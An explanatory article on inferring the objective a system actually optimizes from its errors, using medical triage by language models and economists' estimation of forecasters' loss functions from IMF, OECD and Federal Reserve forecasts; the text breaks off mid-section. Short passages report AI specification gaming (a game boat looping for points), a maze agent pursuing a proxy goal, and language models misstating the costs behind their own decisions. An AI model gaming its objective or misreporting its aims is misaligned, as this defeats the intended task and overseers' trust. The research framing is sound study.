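# Inferring the objective an AI system actually optimizes from its pattern of errors

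## How can a mistake show what a system is trying to achieve?

Inferring an objective from errors means working backwards from a system's mistakes to the aim that best explains them. Economists do this with forecasters, whose predictions often miss in one direction more than the other. Computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. More recently, researchers have applied the same reasoning to classifiers and language models. The method is useful to outsiders, who often cannot see a system's training data, code or instructions but can usually collect its decisions and compare them with what turned out to be true.

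Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. It flags 1,000 people, of whom 95 are ill, so it raises 905 false alarms and misses 5 cases. These errors make sense if the program treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. They would be a poor result if it were trying to be as accurate as possible, because flagging nobody would produce only 100 errors instead of 910.

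Real systems differ in this way. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalysed a test of medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. It used 576 written cases, 64 of them clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service built on a language model, caught about 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. Several other models caught between 94% and 100% of the emergencies and needlessly sent between 12% and 28% of the other patients. ChatGPT Health may have put more weight on avoiding needless visits than the others did, but that depends on what "objective" means and on what else could have produced the same errors.

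### Stated, training and revealed objectives

The *stated objective* is the developer's, the operator's or the system's own description of what the system optimizes. The *training objective* is the loss or reward that developers used to train it. A loss function scores each pairing of a decision and an outcome, with lower scores being better, while a reward function scores states, actions or outputs, with higher scores being better. The *revealed objective* is the one that best explains the observed behaviour, given assumptions about the system's beliefs and abilities.

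Rudner and Toner (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* between what designers want, the proxy they write into the system, and what the system does once deployed. An auditor can look up what a company says it wants, though the company may want something else.

Training objectives differ from stated ones mainly because somebody has to turn an intention into a formula. Rudner and Toner give the example of a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted strong candidates, but the tool learned from its training data to favour résumés like those of people Amazon had already hired, and to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". An attempt to match past hiring explains those errors much better than an attempt to find good candidates. In other cases the system finds a loophole that nobody foresaw. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification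 gaming, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game looped around a harbour collecting points and never finished the race.

Even a correctly specified reward does not guarantee that a system will pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. During training, nobody could tell whether the agent was seeking doors or red objects. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may head for the red objects.

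Mistakes can also come from ordinary training problems. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent is given and the reward it seems to be optimizing. The causes they list include rewards that come too rarely, training that stalls early and too little exploration. An agent that misses a goal because it explored too little isn't necessarily pursuing a different one.

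Asking the system what it is trying to achieve is also unreliable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that language models often misstate the costs their own decisions reflect.

### The threshold rule

For a yes-or-no decision, the link between the harm from each kind of error and behaviour takes only a few lines to derive. Let $p$ be the probability that a person is ill. Let $C_{FP}$ be the extra harm from a false alarm (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the extra harm from a miss (a false negative), each compared with making the right decision for that person.

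Flagging the person does harm only if they are healthy, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving them alone does harm only if they are ill, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is the cheaper option when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > p^{*} = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold $p^{*}$ is 50%. The worse a miss is relative to a false alarm, the lower the threshold. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can therefore be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Many of its refusals will then be mistakes, but a bank that made fewer of these mistakes could lose more money.

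An observer can run the rule in reverse. Someone who knows the threshold can solve for the cost ratio:

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-p^{*}}{p^{*}}.$$

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) work through a medical case in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*. Suppose a man would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Among 100 men with exactly that risk, a biopsy for everyone would mean 80 unnecessary procedures, while a biopsy for no one would mean 20 missed cancers. At his threshold, the man is indifferent between those outcomes, so he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (0.8 divided by 0.2).

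The calculation yields only the ratio between the costs. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision. Costs of 1 and 4 produce the same behaviour as costs of 100 and 400, so we can't tell from the errors whether a system's objective penalizes both mistakes heavily or both lightly.

Dividing false alarms by misses doesn't show how much worse the program treats a miss than a false alarm. In the screening example, 905 false alarms and 5 misses give a ratio of 181 to 1, but those totals also depend on how common the disease is and how well the program can detect it. The relative weight of a miss comes instead from the lowest chance of illness at which the program still flagged someone. If that chance was 2%, it implies that the program treats a miss as about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. If it was 5%, the figure is 19 times. The same 905 and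 5 are compatible with either. A program that always knew who was ill would make no errors, so its record couldn't show how it weighed them.

The rule also explains how a system trained to weigh misses and false alarms equally can make decisions that favor avoiding one of them. Suppose doctors consider a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer could build that weight into the loss function, or train without it and then flag every X-ray with more than a 1% chance of pneumonia. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared weighted training with unweighted training whose predictions they adjusted afterwards. On chest X-rays, the unweighted training did better even by the 99-to-1 measure, cutting the loss for pneumonia by about 7% on average over five runs. Their explanation is that with a very heavy weight, a high prediction keeps the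 loss low almost regardless of the image, so learning what the image shows reduces the loss less. A mismatch between training and revealed objectives therefore doesn't by itself show that something went wrong.

### Other explanations for the same error

This assumes that the system's probabilities are sound and that it acts on them. Often neither assumption is safe. In the triage test, ChatGPT Health advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within a day or two.

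The system may treat a needless trip to the emergency department as nearly as bad as a missed emergency, which is not the objective a doctor would want. Or it may have misjudged the risk, putting the chance of an emergency at 2% when the symptoms warranted 60%. It may also have lacked information, because the description left out a blood test that would have settled the matter.

A mistake can also come from limited ability. A system can have a reasonable probability and clear instructions about costs and still fail to combine them. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small language models this kind of problem, with the costs of each error in the prompt. When the models had to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had reported in the same response.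 It would be a mistake to infer a cost ratio from those decisions. A bad answer may also be due to chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on the next run.

A single bad answer fits all of these explanations, but they predict different patterns across many answers. Chance errors are scattered and tend to change when someone runs the same case again. Missing information produces errors that cluster where the description lacks detail and disappear once someone supplies the missing fact. Weak ability causes errors on hard cases, usually in both directions. Errors from a false belief are often confined to one subject, so a system that underrates diabetic emergencies gets those wrong but handles strokes well. A different objective should produce errors that lean the same way across subjects, mostly in uncertain cases.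 Those errors should also shift when someone changes the stakes but not the evidence, provided the system takes the new stakes into account.

These are tendencies, and some of them overlap. A system that underestimates the likelihood of every kind of emergency makes much the same errors as one that gives little weight to missing them. Telling the two apart takes experiments that vary the system's beliefs and the consequences of its errors separately.

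Reported probabilities help a great deal, because each decision then puts a limit on how much worse the system treats a miss than a false alarm. Suppose a system refers a patient to whom it gives a 25% chance of an emergency. By the threshold rule, it must be treating a miss as at least 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it does not refer a patient at 15%, it must be treating a miss as at most about 5.7 times as bad. Together, the two decisions place the ratio between 3 and about 5.7. These limits hold whether or not either patient turned out to be ill, so with this method correct decisions are as useful as mistakes.

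Now suppose the same system fails to refer a patient at 40%, which would require a ratio of at most 1.5. No fixed ratio fits all three decisions. The analyst must assume that at least one decision was a slip, that the system acts on probabilities other than those it reports, or that its costs vary from patient to patient. An assumption that links an objective to behaviour is called a *behavioural model*, and no one can infer an objective without one. The simplest model assumes that the system optimizes perfectly. A model that allows for random slips can accommodate inconsistent decisions, but it also lets the analyst dismiss inconvenient ones as noise.

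In the triage data, the probabilities the models gave ranked patients by urgency very accurately. They scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Poor medical knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the differences between the models. Yamin and colleagues attribute those differences mainly to implicit priorities, which seems right for the stronger models.

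A preference for fewer referrals cannot fully explain ChatGPT Health's errors. At the same false-alarm rate, it could have caught more emergencies by following the probabilities of GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly runs on. Moving the referral threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so it cannot explain extra misses without a reduction in false alarms.

### What "optimizes" means here

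Saying that a triage tool optimizes for few referrals may mean only that its decisions look as if someone had chosen them to keep referrals down. It may also mean that something inside the tool represents this goal and searches for ways to reach it. The revealed objective is only a description of the tool's decisions, not a claim about the mechanism that produces them.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. People designed the cap to keep water in the bottle, and it does, but nothing in the cap pursues that goal. On their account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. They call what a system appears to optimize its "behavioral objective", and they concede that even a brick has one, which is to do whatever the brick does.

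Even with that concession, the exercise can be informative, because descriptions vary in how much they explain. An "objective" that merely lists a system's past decisions predicts nothing, but a single cost ratio that correctly predicts a thousand new decisions is a real finding, however the system works internally. Economists are used to this "as if" reasoning. Autor and colleagues, for example, analyse a classifier as though it first formed probabilities and then chose a prediction, while noting that it need not work that way.

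The claim that a system computes its decisions from an internal goal is stronger than the claim that the goal fits its past behaviour. The difference matters when conditions change, because only the stronger claim gives reason to expect the system to keep pursuing that goal in unfamiliar settings.

### The model and its operator

Errors can also come from more than one source. Autor and colleagues divide a decision system into a model, which turns an X-ray into a probability, and a rule that turns the probability into advice. Developers train the model, but the *operator* (the person or organisation that chooses, configures and deploys the system) often decides the rule, and may set a threshold, write instructions or add filters. Two hospitals could use the same model, with one flagging patients at a 2% probability and the other at 20%, and their records would suggest very different priorities.

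For example, ChatGPT Health's operator has not disclosed the service's instructions, safeguards or exact configuration, and the version tested is no longer available. Its errors are therefore evidence about the product as a whole. An auditor would have to test the model separately to learn about it, and would need to know which settings the operator controlled and what the alternatives were to learn about the operator. The product makes some trade-off between kinds of error even if the operator never considered it, because a model without instructions on how to weigh them still has to apply some threshold.

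## How do economists recover a forecaster's loss function from its errors?

A forecaster predicts a quantity, such as next year's growth or budget deficit, so its errors have a size as well as a direction. Economists care about these errors because much of economic theory assumes that people form expectations rationally, meaning that they use the information they have efficiently. Surveys have recorded forecasts for decades, so researchers can test this assumption by comparing the forecasts with what happened. Many forecasters repeatedly missed in the same direction, and economists often concluded that they were not using their information efficiently.

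Here, an error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

### Why bias looked irrational

That conclusion depends on squared loss, under which the cost of an error is its square. Let $\mu$ be the average outcome to expect given everything the forecaster knows, $\sigma^2$ the variance around that average, and $f$ the forecast. The expected loss is

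$$E[(y-f)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - f)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $f=\mu$. The best forecast is therefore the mean, and its errors average zero. The errors are also unpredictable, because if they tended to be positive after oil prices rose, the forecaster could lower its loss by raising its forecasts at those times.

The standard tests of rationality check these two properties. One checks whether the average error is zero. Another, which Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced in 1969, fits a straight line to actual values plotted against forecasts and checks whether it has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Others test whether the errors are related to anything the forecaster already knew.

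Squared loss treats a forecast that is 2 points too high as just as bad as one that is 2 points too low, often without good reason. A company that underestimates demand loses sales and customers, while one that overestimates it pays for extra production and storage. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argue that researchers kept assuming squared loss largely because it was convenient. They cite a 1991 study by Leitch and Tanner of commercial interest-rate forecasts. The forecasts did very badly on squared error but very well at predicting whether rates would rise or fall, which mattered more to clients trading on them.

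### Why bias can be optimal

Suppose that each unit of under-prediction adds $\alpha$ to the loss and each unit of over-prediction adds $1-\alpha$. By the threshold rule from medical screening, a small increase in the forecast lowers the expected loss as long as the probability of a higher outcome is above $1-\alpha$. The best forecast is therefore the value that the outcome falls below with probability $\alpha$.

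A company that considers a shortage four times as costly as a surplus of the same size has an $\alpha$ of 0.8. It should choose a forecast that will turn out too high 80% of the time, so most of its errors (actual minus forecast) will be negative. Lowering the forecast to balance the errors would cost it money.

The best margin also depends on how uncertain the outcome is, since a company that knew demand exactly would need no margin at all. Clive Granger studied forecasting under general cost functions in 1969. Hal Varian and later Arnold Zellner, in 1986, worked with a loss called linex, which grows roughly exponentially for errors in one direction and roughly linearly in the other:

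$$L(e) = \exp(ae) - ae - 1.$$

If $a$ is positive, under-prediction causes a greater loss than over-prediction of the same size. For a normally distributed outcome with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the best forecast is $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$, so the optimal bias doubles when the variance doubles. In 1997, Christoffersen and Diebold extended this kind of analysis to variables whose volatility, and therefore optimal bias, changes over time.

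### Working back from errors to costs

If asymmetric loss produces bias, the bias should carry information about the loss. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann worked out how to extract that information in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), which they revised as *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss* (2005). They looked for the loss function that would make the forecasts rational, whereas earlier researchers had assumed a loss function and tested whether the forecaster was rational.

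They start with a family of loss functions:

$$L(e) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,|e|^p & \text{if } e \ge 0 \\ (1-\alpha)\,|e|^p & \text{if } e < 0. \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the asymmetry. The loss from an under-prediction is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss from an over-prediction of the same size. The exponent $p$ sets how quickly the loss grows with the size of the error. Squared loss is the case where $p=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The analyst chooses $p$, usually 1 or 2, and estimates $\alpha$.

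The next step uses the fact that a forecaster who has minimized its expected loss cannot gain from a small change to its forecasts. Differentiating the loss with respect to the forecast, and dropping a constant, gives

$$E\big[(\mathbf{1}(e<0) - \alpha)\,|e|^{p-1}\big] = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(e<0)$ equals 1 for a negative error and 0 otherwise. Economists call this a moment condition, because it says that the average of some quantity must be zero. Replacing the expectation with the average over the observed errors and solving for $\alpha$ gives

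$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{sum of } |e|^{p-1} \text{ over the negative errors}}{\text{sum of } |e|^{p-1} \text{ over all errors}}.$$

Take a forecaster with these ten errors: −1.0, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, +0.4 and +1.6.

With $p=1$, every error counts as 1, so $\hat\alpha$ is the share of errors that are negative, which is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. With $p=2$, each error counts in proportion to its size. Ignoring signs, the negative errors add up to 4.0 and all the errors to 6.0, so $\hat\alpha$ is about 0.67. The same formula works for $p=3$, where each error counts by its square.

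| Assumed exponent | Estimated $\alpha$ | Cost of under-prediction relative to over-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| $p=2$ | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| $p=3$ | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Depending on the exponent, the same ten errors imply that under-prediction is four times as bad as over-prediction, twice as bad or slightly less bad. The estimates differ because of the single large miss of +1.6. If loss rises steeply with the size of the error, a forecaster that weighted under-prediction heavily would have raised its forecasts further to avoid such a miss. Estimating the ratio therefore requires knowing, or guessing, how loss grows with the size of the error.

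Ten errors are also too few to estimate $\alpha$ precisely. Even if $p=1$ is right and the errors are independent, a 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The loss from an under-prediction could be slightly smaller than the loss from an over-prediction of the same size, or almost 40 times as large.

### Testing whether any loss in the family fits

With one equation and one unknown, some value of $\alpha$ can explain any bias, so bias alone can never show that a forecaster was irrational. Elliott and colleagues need further equations to make the theory testable.

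These come from information the forecaster had at the time. Let $v$ be some such variable, like the previous error or last year's deficit. Then a rational forecaster's errors must also satisfy

$$E\big[v\,(\mathbf{1}(e<0) - \alpha)\,|e|^{p-1}\big] = 0.$$

Otherwise the forecaster could lower its loss by adjusting its forecasts whenever $v$ was high.

Suppose the forecaster in the example made five forecasts after sales had risen and five after they had fallen, and both positive errors came after a rise. With $p=1$, the errors after a rise imply an $\alpha$ of 0.6, while those after a fall imply an $\alpha$ of 1. If the forecaster has one fixed loss function and used the sales figures properly, both groups should imply about the same $\alpha$. In a long record, a gap this large would be evidence that at least one of those conditions fails, but with ten forecasts it could easily be chance.

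With several variables there are several equations but only one unknown, so in real data no value of $\alpha$ satisfies them all exactly. The *generalized method of moments* picks the value that brings all the averages as close to zero as possible, giving more weight to those estimated more precisely. The right weights depend on $\alpha$, so the analyst starts with simple weights, estimates $\alpha$, updates the weights and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

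Even at the best $\alpha$, the averages will not all be zero, and the *over-identification test* measures how far from zero they are together. If some $\alpha$ in the family makes the forecasts efficient, in large samples the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of equations minus one. A value too large for that distribution means that no $\alpha$ in the family can account for the errors.

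The analyst doesn't need to know how the forecaster made its predictions, only a few variables that the forecaster could have used. But the method assumes that $\alpha$ stayed constant and that the analyst chose the right $p$. If the test rejects, the forecaster may have wasted information, or its loss function may lie outside the family.

### What budget forecasts revealed

In the 2002 version of their paper, Elliott and colleagues applied the method to government budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The IMF forecasts covered the G7 countries from 1976 to 1995, giving 20 errors per country for each forecast horizon. The OECD forecasts covered France, Germany, Italy and the UK, with 18 to 21 errors each. Budget forecasts are a good test case because the organizations making them face political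 pressure and may find one kind of error more embarrassing than the other.

The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the UK and the US predicted too large a deficit in either 15 or 17 of the 20 years. With $p=1$, the estimates of $\alpha$ for these four countries were at or below 0.25 when the estimation also used information such as the previous error, and tests rejected symmetric loss at the 1% level. An $\alpha$ of 0.25 implies that the IMF treated a deficit above its forecast as three times as bad as one the same amount below it. The OECD's current-year forecasts showed significant asymmetry at the 5% level for Germany and Italy.

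Elliott and colleagues rejected rationality under symmetric loss in 36 tests at the 5% level. When they allowed any $\alpha$, they rejected rationality in only 7. With $p=2$, the counts were 40 and 7. Some of this drop is automatic, because a test that uses only the average error cannot reject once $\alpha$ is free. The drop is still large, and none of the seven rejections at either exponent involved a current-year forecast.

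Even allowing for asymmetric loss, the IMF's year-ahead forecasts for the UK failed the test under both exponents. Artis and Marcellino had earlier studied the same data with a two-step version of the asymmetric squared loss and concluded that the IMF's forecasts were inefficient for five countries. Elliott and colleagues reply that this procedure ignored the uncertainty in the first step, which matters a great deal with 20 observations. But the small sample also makes it harder for Elliott and colleagues' own test to detect a forecaster who wastes information.

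The results for the other countries do not fit neatly with the idea that the IMF simply preferred to be cautious. Its $\alpha$ was exactly 0.5 for France and 0.65 for Canada, where the value suggests a preference for forecasting deficits that were too small. An organization with a single attitude to budget errors should have a similar $\alpha$ everywhere. The IMF may have faced different pressures from different governments, or its economists may have been too gloomy about some countries and too hopeful about Canada. Elliott and colleagues do not try to determine which.

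### How small asymmetries mislead the standard tests

It might seem that researchers could ignore asymmetric loss unless it was extreme. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, which appeared in a journal in 2008, shows why they can't. For a rational forecaster with $p=2$, the average error is

$$E[e] = (1-2\alpha)\,E|e|.$$

The ten errors above fit this formula. Their average size is 0.6 and $\alpha$ is two-thirds, which gives an average error of −0.2. A test based on squared loss counts all of that bias as a mistake.

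Even a small asymmetry can lead the standard test to reject the rationality of a rational forecaster. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4, so the forecaster regards over-prediction as one and a half times as bad as under-prediction. If its errors are roughly normal, the test will wrongly reject rationality half the time with about 150 forecasts. Elliott and colleagues found that stronger asymmetry could raise the chance of a false rejection to 90%.

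An asymmetric loss function can also hide irrationality. A forecaster may have a bad model that pushes its predictions up and a loss function that pushes them down. If the two effects cancel out, the average error is zero and the forecaster appears rational. By one calculation, a bias as large as 3.5 standard errors could go almost undetected this way. An unbiased record is therefore weak evidence of either good forecasting or symmetric loss.

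They tested these ideas on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running quarterly US survey. They used forecasts of growth in nominal output, the value of everything the economy produces before adjusting for inflation, from 108 people who had each made at least 20 forecasts. Of the 108, 90 forecast too little growth on average. Depending on which information the test included, they rejected rationality under symmetric loss for between 19 and 56 forecasters at the 5% level. When they let $\alpha$ vary, which allows asymmetric loss, they rejected it for between 3 and 14. Chance alone would produce about 5 rejections.

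Most of the estimates of $\alpha$ fell between 0.3 and 0.5. That is reassuring, because an estimated preference has to fit what else is known about the people involved, and it would be hard to believe that forecasters treat one error as 50 times as bad as the other. Economists face a similar problem with share prices, where standard models can explain the high historical returns only if investors are implausibly afraid of risk.

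One way to check is to compare people who should have different preferences. Academics have less reason to bias their forecasts than economists who work for a bank or a manufacturer. Elliott and colleagues used a second survey that recorded employers and found that $\alpha$ was closer to 0.5 for academics. Assuming symmetric loss, they rejected rationality at the 10% level for none of the 6 academics, 1 of the 12 industry economists and 6 of the 15 bank economists. The groups are tiny, but the difference is in the predicted direction.

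A forecaster whose income depends on clients thinking well of its abilities may bias its predictions to improve its reputation. The estimated $\alpha$ would then reflect the forecaster's incentives rather than the harm done by a wrong growth forecast.

### Testing without choosing a loss function

The family with $\alpha$ and $p$ is convenient, but real forecasters' loss functions may not belong to it. *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality* (Patton and Timmermann, 2005) shows that analysts can assume less about the loss function if they assume more about the variable being forecast.

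Suppose that the loss depends only on the error, and that only the mean of the variable changes predictably over time, while the spread and shape of the uncertainty around it stay the same. Then the best margin between the forecast and the mean is the same in every period, whatever the loss function. The errors may be biased, but nothing the forecaster knew should help predict them. An analyst can test this without estimating the loss function.

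Many variables, particularly in finance, also go through calm and turbulent periods. For a class of loss functions that includes the family above, the best forecast is then

$$f_t = \mu_t + \gamma\,\sigma_t,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation expected for that period and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the loss function. The bias is larger in turbulent times, so the errors become partly predictable even though the forecaster is doing everything right. What stays constant is the probability that the outcome will be below the forecast. An analyst can record a 1 each time that happens and a 0 each time it doesn't, and check whether anything the forecaster knew predicts the pattern of ones and zeros.

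Patton and Timmermann first applied their tests to the median inflation forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 84 quarters, from 1983 to 2003. The forecasts were too high by 0.35 percentage points on average, far more than chance would explain. But the spread of the errors looked stable, and errors did not help predict later ones up to 12 quarters ahead. Patton and Timmermann conclude that the forecasts were not optimal under squared loss but could have been optimal under some other loss.

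That conclusion is fairly weak, because a forecaster who wrongly believed every quarter that inflation would be 0.35 points higher than it was would produce the same errors and pass the same test. The test only detects mistakes that vary with what the forecaster knew, so it cannot distinguish a constant mistake from a deliberate margin.

When neither set of assumptions is safe, Patton and Timmermann propose estimating the shape of the loss function. They model the extra loss from a slightly larger error as connected straight lines, which can represent many different loss functions, and estimate the slopes by the generalized method of moments. They later applied this method to the Federal Reserve's forecasts. The method requires conditions to vary over time. If every error were an independent draw from the same distribution, all the equations would reduce to one, and the analyst could estimate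 only one number.

The flexible version also needs a lot of data. In 2007, Patton and Timmermann warned that one form of it seemed to require at least 1,000 observations (250 years of a quarterly survey) before its rate of false rejections came close to the intended level.

### Estimating what the forecaster reports

There is a more basic objection to estimating a loss function from forecasts and outcomes, which is that very different loss functions can lead to exactly the same forecasts. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, point to a result that Savage published in 1971. For any smooth convex function $\varphi$, the loss

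$$L(f,y) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(f) - \varphi'(f)(y-f)$$

makes the mean the best forecast. Squared loss is the case where $\varphi(y)=y^2$. But $\varphi(y)=e^y$ works just as well, and it is far from symmetric. If the actual value is 0, a forecast of 1 costs 1.00 and a forecast of −1 costs only 0.26. A forecaster with this loss treats some over-predictions as almost four times as bad as under-predictions of the same size, yet its errors average zero. Elliott and colleagues avoid the problem only by assuming that the loss depends on the error alone and has a particular form. More general theorems set out when a loss function can be recovered.

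Schmidt and colleagues therefore suggest estimating which summary of its beliefs the forecaster reports. A forecaster might assign probabilities to a range of outcomes and report the mean, the median or something more cautious. The natural candidates for a cautious forecast are quantiles and expectiles. The 80% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below, and it is the best forecast for $p=1$ and $\alpha=0.8$. Expectiles are the corresponding summaries for $p=2$, and they generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median.

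This makes the question easier to answer, but some ambiguity remains. In one of their simulations, the forecaster always reports a value a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean of a normal distribution. That value is both the 40% quantile and the 35% expectile, and no amount of data of this kind could show which one the forecaster was reporting. If it was the quantile, over-prediction is 1.5 times as bad as under-prediction; if it was the expectile, about 1.9 times. The disagreement between $p=1$ and $p=2$ in the ten-error example is therefore not due only to the small sample.

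They also allow the summary to change with circumstances, so that a forecaster can be cautious at some times and bold at others. A test's ability to detect such a pattern depends heavily on the information the analyst gives it. In simulations with 250 forecasts, they tried to fit a steadily changing quantile to a forecaster whose quantile moved in cycles. The test detected the mismatch 97% of the time when they included the forecast itself among the variables, and 10% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate, when they left it out.

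In one example, Schmidt and colleagues compared 2,192 daily rain forecasts for London with the rain that fell. The forecasts came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' computer model of the atmosphere, which experts have adjusted over many years without necessarily writing down what they were trying to achieve. Schmidt and colleagues firmly rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts always corresponded to the same expectile, but a version in which the expectile rose with the amount of rain forecast fitted well. They estimated that a forecast of 1 millimetre corresponds to roughly the 42% expectile and one of 10 millimetres to roughly the 70% expectile.

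If these figures reflect the model's loss function, over-prediction counts as slightly worse than under-prediction when the model forecasts drizzle, and under-prediction counts as more than twice as bad as over-prediction when it forecasts heavy rain. People who did not want to miss a storm could have adjusted the model this way over years. But the pattern could also be an ordinary forecasting error. Any model that makes noisy predictions will tend to overshoot on the days when it predicts the most rain, because those are often the days when the noise pushed the prediction up. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that a poor forecast can pass as optimal if the analyst allows a flexible enough set of summaries, because an assumed objective that can vary more freely with circumstances can account for more errors.

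## What did forecast errors reveal about the Federal Reserve?

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forecasts inflation and also influences it by setting interest rates. Its forecast errors might therefore show which outcomes it most wanted to avoid, as well as how accurate its forecasts were. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the rates, staff prepare forecasts in a document called the Green Book. The bank releases these forecasts about five years later, and the record goes back to the 1960s.

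In 2000, Christina and David Romer tested the Green Book's inflation forecasts from 1965 to 1991. The average error was close to zero, and they concluded that the Federal Reserve's staff used their information efficiently. *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts* (Capistrán Carmona, 2005; journal version 2008) showed that the forecasts had two opposite biases, which roughly cancelled out in the average.

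### Two biases that cancelled out

Capistrán Carmona used quarterly forecasts from 1968 to 1998, for the current quarter and up to four quarters ahead. Inflation usually turned out higher than the staff had forecast until about 1979, and lower after that. The Romers' data included enough of both periods for the errors to offset each other.

From late 1979 to 1998, the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too high by about half a percentage point on average. Before 1975, its one-quarter-ahead forecasts were too low by an average of about 0.7 points, or 1.7 points when measured against later revisions of the inflation figures.

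Capistrán Carmona also ran tests that search the data for dates when the average error changed, and found two, around 1975 and around 1979. A run of some very large errors ended at the first date, and the bias changed direction at the second. Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, and both he and his successor, Alan Greenspan, had a reputation for strongly opposing inflation. But the second oil shock also hit the economy around 1979, so the date alone doesn't show that the bank's priorities had changed.

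### A bank that aims below its target

Capistrán Carmona estimated the loss function behind these errors using the method of Elliott and colleagues with an asymmetric version of squared loss. For the period since Volcker's appointment, the estimated asymmetry was 0.80, which means that under-predicting inflation produced four times the loss of over-predicting it by the same amount. For the earlier period, the estimate was 0.25, which means that under-predicting produced a third of the loss.

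Neither ratio is precise. The later estimate uses 76 quarters, and its standard error implies a 95% range from a little over 2 to almost 9. The earlier estimate uses only 41 quarters and is compatible with ratios from near 0 to near 1.

He then tested whether a single asymmetry could explain the errors given other information the staff had, such as their past errors and the forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The tests did not reject rationality in either period, but they are weak with so little data. In his simulations with 100 forecasts, the test failed to detect forecasters who had an asymmetry of 0.8 and also misused information in a way that pushed their forecasts up. He notes that using other variables can avoid this problem, and he tried several.

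His explanation for the bias starts with a bank that has an inflation target but can't control inflation exactly. Suppose the target is 3%, and the bank considers inflation above it much worse than inflation below it. The bank will set interest rates slightly higher than it needs to hit 3% on average, so that inflation averages perhaps 2.5%. With the linex loss from the previous section, average inflation will be

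$$E[\pi] = \pi^{T} - \frac{a\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\pi^{T}$ is the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of inflation and $a$ measures how much worse the bank considers an overshoot.

In this model, the bank's official forecast adds a margin of caution to its best guess of 2.5%, and the bank sets interest rates to bring the official forecast to 3%. The official forecasts are therefore half a point too high on average, although the bank understands the economy perfectly well. According to this account, the bank had the opposite fear before Volcker and let inflation run above its target.

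The Federal Reserve had no official inflation target in those years, so Capistrán Carmona compared inflation with the forecasts instead, since the target and the forecast are equal in his model. This requires the target to move whenever the forecast does, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

If the bias came from caution, it should grow with uncertainty, which could distinguish it from an ordinary mistake. Capistrán Carmona used disagreement among commercial forecasters as a proxy for uncertainty and found that it was related to the errors. But his regression had no constant term, so over-predicting by half a point every quarter would also have produced a significant result.

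### More variables and more years

Inflation is only one of the Federal Reserve's concerns. *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and State Dependence in Federal Reserve Forecasts* (Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues, 2020) studies one-quarter-ahead Green Book forecasts of inflation, unemployment and output growth from 1967 to 2011. It uses a loss function in which the loss from one error can depend on the other errors. For example, under-predicting inflation might be worse when growth also turns out lower than expected.

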